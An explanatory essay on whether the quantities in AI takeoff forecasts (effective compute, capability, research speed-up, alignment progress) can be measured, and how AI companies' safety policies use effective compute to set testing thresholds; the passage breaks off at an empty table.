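# Can the quantities in AI takeoff forecasts be measured? Effective compute, capability, research speed-up and alignment progress

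## What a takeoff forecast needs to measure

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to surpassing humans at all of it. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last and, usually, when it will start. The length matters because governments and AI companies could do little about a problem that appears and grows within six months, but more about one that develops over fifteen years. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so forecasters can't extrapolate from earlier ones. Instead, they split the question into quantities that they hope to estimate separately, then combine the estimates with equations.

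Most of these quantities come from the way developers build AI. A modern AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the outputs. Each arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition, is one FLOP, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. For language models of the usual kind, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates this total with the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run an example forward through the network and about four to work backwards and find the corrections. A network of ten billion parameters that sees a trillion fragments of text once therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.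 GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, needed about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

Developers test what a trained model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### From money to automated research

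More training compute has so far tended to produce more capable models, and most quantitative takeoff forecasts rely on this trend. These forecasts start with spending on chips, which supply training compute by running for weeks or months. Better algorithms, data and training methods, together called software progress, let developers reach the same capability with fewer floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters multiply training compute by the size of that saving to get effective compute. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software.

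The forecast then has to estimate how much effective compute it takes before AI can do a fifth of all office work, or write all of an AI company's code. Sufficiently capable AI takes over part of the research that produces better AI. That research improves software, which raises effective compute and creates a feedback loop. If each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before, progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, automation gives a boost that fades unless AI companies keep adding chips.

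Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report covers the chain without the loop. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, roughly AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She first needed the amount of compute that such training would take with the methods of 2020, and for her main family of estimates she used this formula:

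training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of thinking at human speed. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, and her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α are constants from research on how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size. H is the horizon length, which is roughly the number of seconds the model thinks before it gets one useful piece of feedback. H could be a few minutes or much less for a model that handles customer service calls, and years for abilities that natural selection shaped over whole lifetimes.

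Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Depending on the choice of H, her median requirement ran from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. The requirement is proportional to H, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which accounts for almost all of this spread of seven orders of magnitude. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a property of a training problem that nobody had yet posed. She added other anchors, including the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, weighted them all by judgement, and compared the result with projections of chip prices, spending and software progress.

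Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements and closed the loop. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ends at 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year. He then calculates the duration as one would for a car journey, as distance over speed. The distance is what he calls the effective FLOP gap: how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do only 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from about one to about eight plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, and because

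effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

the growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole.

A simple calculation with humans doing all the research gave an average speed of about half an order of magnitude a year, and so a takeoff of eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthened the takeoff to about twelve years, and letting AI automate a growing share of research and of the economy shortened it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the gap. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes two years to cross and a gap of eight takes sixteen.

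There is little evidence on the size of the gap. One argument for a small gap starts from chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and a network three times larger, with data in proportion, needs roughly ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees fall below the 20% mark, a single order of magnitude might take AI through the whole takeoff. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer suggested a rebuttal. Primates share one cognitive design, so a bigger primate brain would overtake humans at everything at about the same time, whereas AI has a different design and will probably become useful in many fields long before it is better than humans in all of them. The reviewer put more trust in evidence from the differences between tasks. Among tests for language models alone, the hardest seem to need at least four orders of magnitude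 more compute than the easiest. Tasks that a model has to learn by acting and being rewarded could add another four.

The third forecasting model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* and starts from time horizons instead of using the brain as a benchmark. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. The forecasters extend the trend until it reaches a length they judge sufficient for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. They convert that point into an amount of effective compute. In the model, the share of coding work that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute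 grows, approaching 100% at that amount.

Coding is only the first of three stages. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at picking and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Throughout, research effort is the product of taste and the rate at which the project can run experiments, which depends on both labour and chips. Software efficiency S then grows at a proportional rate of

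research effort ÷ S^β,

where β expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find. When taste improves fast enough to outrun β, each doubling comes sooner than the last even with a fixed stock of chips. The end point is superintelligence, which the group defines by a ratio: the distance between the AI and the best humans must be twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. That presupposes a scale on which one can compare such distances.

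Davidson's median of three years and a figure from the AI Futures Model therefore cover different periods. Davidson's period runs from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that matches human professionals, while the AI Futures Model's runs from full automation of coding to well past that level. Older writing on takeoff often measured from human-level AI, where Davidson's period ends.

*GATE* (2025) puts compute, algorithms and automation inside a model of the whole economy in which investment responds to returns. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. A simpler model is appealing because only some of the 33 rest on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

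### What counts as a measurement

Measuring a quantity requires a definition of it, a procedure that two people could follow separately and get nearly the same answer, and a unit for comparing how much of it different things have. The result also should not depend on arbitrary choices. For example, a table that is twice as long as a bench is twice as long whether they are measured in inches or centimetres.

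Training compute does well on all four. Anyone who knows the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data can calculate it, and a run that uses ten times as much compute as another does so whatever unit is used.

The share of cognitive tasks that AI can do is a harder case. It has a definition and a unit (per cent), but Davidson grants that it will be hard to measure in practice. An economy has no fixed list of tasks, because new ones keep appearing, and one also has to specify the cost at which AI may do them. Weighting tasks by economic value is a further problem, because a task's share of the economy tends to shrink when it becomes cheap, as may have happened with translation once machines could do it. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore proposed running the analysis again with the economic values of 2000 or 2010. If the forecast changed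 much, it would depend partly on which year's values were used.

An arbitrary convention, such as the zero of the Celsius scale, is harmless unless conclusions depend on it. Davidson calls his 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" and defends it by elimination: 5% could come from one isolated success such as driving, and by 50% the world may already have changed beyond recognition. That defence is reasonable, but the forecast also depends on which tasks he counts. The same simulation gives a median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% for tasks in the general economy, and 4.3 years for tasks in hardware and software research alone. The research figure may be longer because research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and so reaches 20% earlier, before AI has sped anything up very much.

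### Three ways to fall short

Some quantities have no agreed definition. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans, unaided, at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that could do the first could presumably do the second, yet the dates are 69 years apart. More data on AI would not settle which date is the forecast for "human-level AI", because people have not agreed on what the phrase means. Alignment progress, meaning progress in making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is even less well defined, because there are no candidate units for measuring it.

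Other quantities are clearly defined, but only people inside a few companies can observe their inputs. Even training compute falls into this group when the question is about a particular frontier model, because outsiders often do not know the figure, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They know even less about post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long run over text, and there is too little public data to work out how fast the compute for it has grown. In other cases the input is not secret, but nobody has collected it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which also forecasts in terms of effective compute, needs an estimate of how quickly trained judges can tell machine-written text from human-written text. Lacking reliable data, the forecasters drew on an internal poll, and the 85th percentile of their estimate was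 about thirty times the 15th.

A third problem is that a good measurement can be of the wrong quantity for the forecast. Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time from 5% to 30% annual GDP growth, which statisticians can measure easily. But that definition would not count a takeoff in which AI became enormously capable while bottlenecks held growth back. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* found the same fault in part of the evidence for the effective FLOP gap. Researchers can establish how much compute separates a beginner at the board game Go from a champion, but the effective FLOP gap covers the range from the easiest useful task for an AI to the hardest, across all kinds of work. The Go figure could be too high, because only the very best players earn a living from the game and most of the range between beginner and champion has no economic value. It could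 also be too low, because it leaves out how much harder other kinds of work are for a machine. Benchmarks carry a similar risk. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to score well on tests in ways that do not carry over to real use.

This last fault is the easiest to overlook, since the numbers may be precise and anyone can check them. It also tends to follow from a lack of observable data. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, writes that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) if there had been a careful study every six months for the past few years, but there has been no such series. The model instead uses time horizons, which have a long series of measurements, and the forecasters have to guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. Kokotajlo is unsure whether a horizon of one month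 would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years.

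## What effective compute means and when it is a single number

Epoch AI writes effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better software, as a product:

effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a software improvement cuts the training compute needed for a given capability. Suppose an older method needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some capability and a new method needs only 10²³. The gain is then 3, and a model trained by the new method on 10²³ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The older method is the reference method, so effective compute is measured in FLOP spent using that method. Economists similarly state incomes from different decades in the dollars of a single year.

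### The shift between two curves

A developer can train models of several sizes with the old method, test them, and plot their capability against training compute, on a scale where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. This gives a rising curve. A better method gives a second curve further to the left. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-efficiency gain, because equal distances on this scale are equal ratios of compute. The vertical distance is the extra capability from the same compute.

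For example, suppose the old method scores 50 points with 10²¹ FLOP and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the new method always scores 5 points more with the same compute. The new method reaches 75 points with 10²³ FLOP. The old one needs 10^23.5 FLOP to reach that score, which is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much. The factor is also 3.2 at 95 points, so one number describes the improvement at every scale. A second improvement worth 3 points has a gain of about 2. The gains multiply, so the two improvements together have a gain of about 6.3.

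Measuring horizontally needs no unit of capability, which is an advantage because it is hard to say what "twice as capable" means. One only has to establish that two models are equally capable, and then compare what it took to train them. Squaring all the scores, or using any other scale that keeps the models in the same order, would change the vertical distances but not the horizontal ones.

The vertical scale does matter once a forecaster extends a curve beyond the tested models, because the forecaster then has to assume a shape for the curve. Epoch AI suggests that a straight line is a reasonable guess on two scales, its own Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score per model inferred from many benchmarks) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A straight line makes much less sense for the percentage of correct answers on one benchmark, because that percentage can't go above 100.

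### Conditions for a single number

The gain is a single number if the reference method stays fixed, the measure of capability stays fixed, and the curves are parallel.

A reference method must specify both the type of network and how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. Epoch AI counts a better division, known as Chinchilla rebalancing, among the improvements in software. Training an old network with the old division therefore gives a larger estimate of the gain from newer software, because the estimate covers everything developers have learned since that network was new, including how to divide compute. Training the same network with the best division known today gives a smaller estimate that isolates what newer designs add.

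Effective compute also depends on what counts as training compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. A developer who started without BERT would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's training compute.

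Epoch AI notes a further problem with distillation. Developers can normally use an efficiency gain either to reach an old capability with less compute or to reach a higher capability with the same compute. Suppose a company has never trained a model on more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets it reproduce its best model with less compute, which moves the curve of capability against training compute to the left. But spending 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation doesn't get it a better model, because it has no better model to learn from. Multiplying its compute by the apparent gain would overstate what it can build.

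Epoch AI assumes the third condition, parallel curves, to keep its basic picture simple, but at least one set of experiments has found curves with different slopes.

### A worked example with different slopes

Suppose the old and new methods both score 50 with 10²¹ FLOP on an index with no upper limit. Each further tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the old method's score and 12 to the new method's.

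| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute the old method needs to match the new score (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 50 | 50 | 10²¹ | 1 |
| 10²³ | 70 | 74 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 90 | 98 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 |

With 10²³ FLOP the new method scores 74, which is 24 points above the starting level. The old method needs 2.4 tenfold increases in compute to gain 24 points, while the new one needs two. The difference is 0.4, so the old method needs 10^0.4, or 2.5, times as much compute to reach the same score. With 10²⁵ FLOP the difference is 0.8, a factor of 6.3. The same new method has a larger advantage in the second row only because the training run is larger.

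Below 10²¹ FLOP, the old method scores higher. With 10¹⁹ FLOP it scores 30 and the new method scores 26, so a developer who compared them only at that amount of compute would reject the new method, even though it scores higher above 10²¹ FLOP.

One can also ask how much compute the new method saves in reaching the old method's score. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method scores 90. The new method adds the necessary 40 points in 3.33 tenfold increases in compute instead of four, which cuts the compute by a factor of 4.6. The table gives 6.3 because it measures the horizontal distance between the curves at a score of 98 rather than 90. At any one score, the two questions have the same answer. The gain at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore depends on which method uses that amount of compute.

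### The general formula

Let the old method gain b points per tenfold increase in compute, and the new method q times as many. Let F₀ be an amount of compute at which the new method is d points ahead. A model trained by the new method on F FLOP then scores

d + q × b × log₁₀(F/F₀)

points more than the old method scored with F₀. Dividing by b gives the number of tenfold increases that the old method needs to catch up. The new method itself used log₁₀(F/F₀) of them, and subtracting these leaves the gain G:

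log₁₀ G = d/b + (q − 1) × log₁₀(F/F₀)

The first term is the new method's advantage at F₀. The second comes from the difference in slopes and grows with the size of the run. If the slopes are equal, q is 1, the second term disappears, and the gain is the same for runs of every size. In the worked example, d is 0 and q is 1.2, so the gain is (F/10²¹)^0.2.

If the old method spends F, one divides the whole right-hand side by q. In the example, this changes 0.8 to 0.67, which gives the factor of 4.6. Scaling up the old method therefore always gives the larger of the two figures when the new method has both an advantage and a steeper curve.

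The increase in compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms can differ from the decrease that 2024 algorithms allow when matching 2020 performance. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho points out that people often treat the two as the same. He expects the difference to matter more over longer periods, such as 2014 to 2024, but notes that there is little reliable experimental evidence on it. Economists have the same problem with inflation, because the rate depends on whether they use the earlier or later year's shopping basket.

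The right figure depends on the use. Cotra stated the training requirement for transformative AI in terms of 2020 methods, so a forecaster who wants to know how close a new model is to that requirement needs the figure from scaling 2020 methods up. A government that wants to know how soon a poorly funded group could reproduce an existing model needs the figure from scaling new methods down.

### Why yearly gains do not simply multiply

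If software triples in efficiency one year and triples again the next, it has become nine times as efficient if the curves are parallel, but usually not if their slopes differ.

A third method, added to the two in the worked example, also scores 50 with 10²¹ FLOP but gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the first year, researchers replace the 10-point method with the 12-point one, compare them at 10²³ FLOP, and find a gain of 2.5. In the second year, they replace the 12-point method with the 15-point one and compare those at 10²⁵ FLOP. The 15-point method scores 110 at that compute, and the 12-point method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the second year's gain is 10. The product of the two yearly gains is 25.

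But the 10-point method needs six tenfold increases in compute to get from a score of 50 to 110, which takes it to 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 100 times as much compute as the newest method needs. Multiplying the yearly gains gives only 25, because the first year's improvement was worth a factor of 2.5 at the score where researchers measured it and is worth a factor of 10 at a score of 110.

Gains multiply when researchers measure all of them at the same score. At 110 points the two gains are 10²⁷/10²⁶ and 10²⁶/10²⁵, the middle term cancels, and the product is 100. This works for curves of any shape. But estimates for successive years tend to come from each year's best models, whose scores differ. If an improvement instead helps small models more than large ones, the curves converge as compute grows, and multiplying gains measured on small models overstates the total.

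Different slopes also make it hard to separate software progress from growth in compute. Suppose a company uses the 12-point method throughout and increases its training runs from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Measured against the 10-point method, its effective compute rises from 2.5 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁵, a factor of about 250. Training compute rises by a factor of 100, so the remaining factor of 2.5 looks like software progress even though the company doesn't change its software.

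This complicates takeoff models. Davidson's equation treats software as a separate factor from chips and spending, and adds up their growth rates. In this example, part of the measured growth in software comes from spending, so that part would stop if the company stopped buying chips. A forecaster who attributed it to research would wrongly expect automated researchers to sustain it on a fixed stock of chips.

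### Dependence on the test

Ho's other concern is what "the same level of performance" means. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to measure how fast the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen. For language models, one could use either of two standard bodies of text, Penn Treebank or WikiText-103, and might get different rates.

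Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on which property researchers track. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after the introduction of FlashAttention, a more efficient way to carry out a central step in the network's calculations.

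Even on a single dataset, the estimate can depend heavily on which score is chosen as the threshold. Ho cites an analysis of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) in which the time for the required compute to halve differed by up to a factor of ten between thresholds. Curves with different slopes would produce this kind of variation, but so would a shortage of data, since only a few models lie near any one threshold.

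Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with the problem by fitting a statistical model to all the data at once, which in effect averages over the thresholds. The result no longer depends on one arbitrary score, but the estimates are noisy because the method needs more good data than usually exists. The method also assumes a particular equation for how performance improves with scale, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

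An average over several tests also depends on the weights chosen. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the compute for programming and half the compute for prose, and that the curves for both are parallel with equal slopes. If programming and prose count equally, the overall gain is 4.5. If programming gets 80% of the weight, the gain is 7.2. More data would make both figures more precise, but the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the forecast. For takeoff, the ability that matters most is AI research, so a gain in predicting text matters only as far as it carries over to research.

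### Gains that do not last

A hypothetical farm grows equal numbers of apples, oranges and pears in 2021. It then grows ten times as many apples in 2022, ten times as many oranges in 2023 and ten times as many pears in 2024. Multiplying the yearly factors gives 1,000, but the farm grows only ten times as much fruit in 2024 as in 2021.

Some critics think much software progress helps only the models of its own time, whereas cheaper chips help with every later training run. For example, strict filtering of training text can make a small model better, but a larger model may need more text than the filter lets through. Training examples chosen to raise scores on one year's tests may do little for the abilities people care about two years later. A forecaster who multiplies such gains over many years will greatly overestimate how far AI has come.

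The usual reply is that most of the important improvements have kept working at larger scales. Language models switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's models use, and the switch still improves performance. Researchers also found a better way to divide compute between network size and data, and it still helps in models newer than the ones they first tried it on. Training models to reason by trial and error will probably keep working too.

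Critics answer that even a lasting improvement counts only if it helps with what is valuable now. Much research has aimed at lowering perplexity. If future models learn most of their useful skills through reinforcement learning, an improvement that still lowers perplexity may add little to those skills.

The objection's arithmetic is correct. Yearly gains can be multiplied only when they refer to the same level of the same capability, and the apples, oranges and pears stand for three different capabilities. Researchers can test how much this inflates actual estimates by training old and new methods side by side on the same data. This is feasible for successive versions of the Transformer but harder for methods a decade apart, because the methods of 2014 might not produce anything comparable to even a small modern model when run with the compute of 2025.

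### New paradigms

The choice of reference method matters most when the new method differs radically from the old one. Suppose researchers discover a kind of AI in which doubling the compute raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so q in the formula is about 10.

Now suppose that further research makes this new kind of AI ten times more efficient. That is one order of magnitude of software progress when measured against the new paradigm, but ten orders of magnitude when measured against today's methods. A forecaster who measured progress against the new paradigm might report that software was improving slowly while AI was advancing much faster than before.

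Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need to reach the same capability, so by definition any increase in capability increases it. But this measure may stop being usable. The old method might never reach the new capability, however much compute it got, and the gain would then be infinite. Even measuring a finite gain of ten orders of magnitude requires extending the old method's curve from, say, 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP, where nobody will ever be able to check it.

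Forecasters can work in either unit as long as they don't mix the two. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap between the start and end of takeoff was four orders of magnitude, which would take eight years to cross at half an order of magnitude a year. If a new method with q = 1.2 arrived at the start, the gap would shrink to 3.3 orders of magnitude in the new method's units, and crossing it at the same rate in those units would take 6.7 years. With q = 10, it would take less than ten months. A forecaster who combined the gap in old units with the growth rate in new units would still get eight years and miss the effect of the new method.

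### Effective compute in company rules

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Thorough testing takes time, so a company needs a rule for how much a model may improve before the next round of tests. Raw training compute is a poor guide because better software can make a model more capable without any increase in training compute.

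In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. The tests were meant to give a warning somewhat below the level of real danger. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the warning level and the danger level, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that a model could not pass both levels between two rounds of tests.

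Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this through the scaling of capabilities, for example through cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The definition has no starting date for the "improvements", so the training method used for comparison is unspecified.

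The omission matters little for a rule of this kind. In the worked example, a fourfold increase in the old method's units is a 3.2-fold increase in the new method's compute, so Anthropic would have tested slightly earlier or later depending on the reference. The choice of reference matters most when forecasters add up progress over many orders of magnitude.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives a more precise definition, in which a K-fold increase in effective compute means the same improvement on relevant tasks as multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic would fully assess a model if it was at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed model on automated tests in risky fields, or once six months' worth of later training and other enhancements had built up. It counted those enhancements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.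 For pretraining, it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but it called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric.

By then Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold margin. In an October 2024 entry in its public record of changes to the policy, it admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the margin (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale.

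Anthropic's 2025 policy also used effective compute to measure progress over whole years, which raises the same problems with multiplication. One threshold concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. A model would cross it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year by multiplying annual factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training, so growth over two average years would be about 1,000-fold.

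The factor of 3 for post-training was an informal estimate. Without it, the two-year factor would be about 140, so the estimate accounts for a factor of nine in the threshold. Multiplying the three figures also assumes that they all refer to the same capability and the same reference method, which Anthropic did not show.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic now considers the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's aggregate capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly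 accounts for much of the increase. It concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Effective compute appears there only in an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only tripled in such a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient.

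OpenAI set a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking and limiting catastrophic risks. The company promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. That makes two rounds of tests for every one under a fourfold rule. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would first fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities so that the tests would show the worst it could do.

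A company can use effective compute to decide when to look for danger, but its decision about safeguards depends on what it finds. Under the later version of OpenAI's framework, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company uses Capabilities Reports to assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework may soon change again, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

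The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold in raw compute instead. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule needs no reference method or benchmark, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold. But the threshold stays fixed as software improves. If methods become ten times more efficient, abilities that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP to train will take 10²⁴, and a model with those abilities will fall below the threshold.

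## Estimating software progress from published models

Forecasters need an estimate of the compute-efficiency gain to convert training compute into effective compute. Most estimates come from released models. Researchers collect each model's training compute, capability score and release date, then use these data to infer how fast software has improved.

### Following the cheapest model at a fixed level

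One way to estimate software progress is to pick a capability level and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. The researcher keeps the first model to reach the level, then each later model that reaches it with less compute than any earlier model that did. If the compute used by these models falls by one order of magnitude a year, software has become ten times more efficient each year. The researcher repeats this at other levels and averages the rates of decline.

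In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index from 5 to 60. On the median line, the compute requirement falls 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. Scher also calculated a mean, weighting the lines by his own judgement, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

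The lines give very different rates. At 45 points the required compute falls 30,000-fold a year, and at 50 points only about twofold. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to attribute to software progress during that week.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same method to check a different estimate. They placed models on a single capability scale inferred from 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and sorted them into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In the ten bands with enough models, the yearly gains ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The gain was 300-fold in the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but tenfold in the band from 1.4 to 1.7, although the two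 bands share two-thirds of their range.

Errors in the compute figures add to the problem, because the method keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute. A model whose figure is ten times too low will probably end up on the line, while one whose figure is ten times too high will usually drop out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of about 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

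### Fitting an equation to all the models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and others avoided choosing a level by fitting one equation to all their models. They started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's error L on a text-prediction test from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

E is the error that remains at any scale, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms express how efficiently a developer uses parameters and data. Ho's team assumed that both terms grow exponentially over time and estimated their growth rates from the fit. Together, the two rates implied that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For comparison, better algorithms in other parts of computer science often have the effect of doubling the available compute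 every one to two years.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses a simpler equation, with capability C in place of error and training compute F in place of parameters and data:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is the natural one. Here k is the slope of the curve, or how much capability rises when a developer adds compute and leaves the software alone. The height of the curve is b, which stands for the quality of the software. (In the previous section's formula, b was a slope.) Better software raises b by some amount Δb and moves the whole curve up without tilting it. A developer who is content with the old capability can then reduce log F by Δb/k, so

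compute-efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but not in software. They found enough data for three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, slightly more than the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model as C − k log F. Among the models that set capability records, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of software progress is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

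The estimate depends on those twelve LLaMA models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k raises the estimated gain because more of the observed rise in capability is then attributed to software, and each unit of that rise is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, they give a range from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

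They also tried two methods to deal with the shortage of model families. Fitting k to all models at once gave a k of 0.22 and a software gain of only 2.7-fold a year. That gain is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software, so part of the software's contribution is counted in k. Estimating k and the yearly rise in b together in one regression gave a gain of 20-fold a year. Compute and software improved at the same time, so these data can't separate their effects well.

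Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added a term for each large developer. They fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of that period and the last. The midpoints of those two parts are about 20 months apart, so the yearly reduction is a little over threefold.

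But a yearly rate makes the trend look steadier than it was. The regression places the whole gain before the middle part of the period (October 2023 to June 2024) and finds no further gain afterwards. Among the 122 models from ten large developers, the shared gain over the full period is only about 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
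|---|---|---|---|---|
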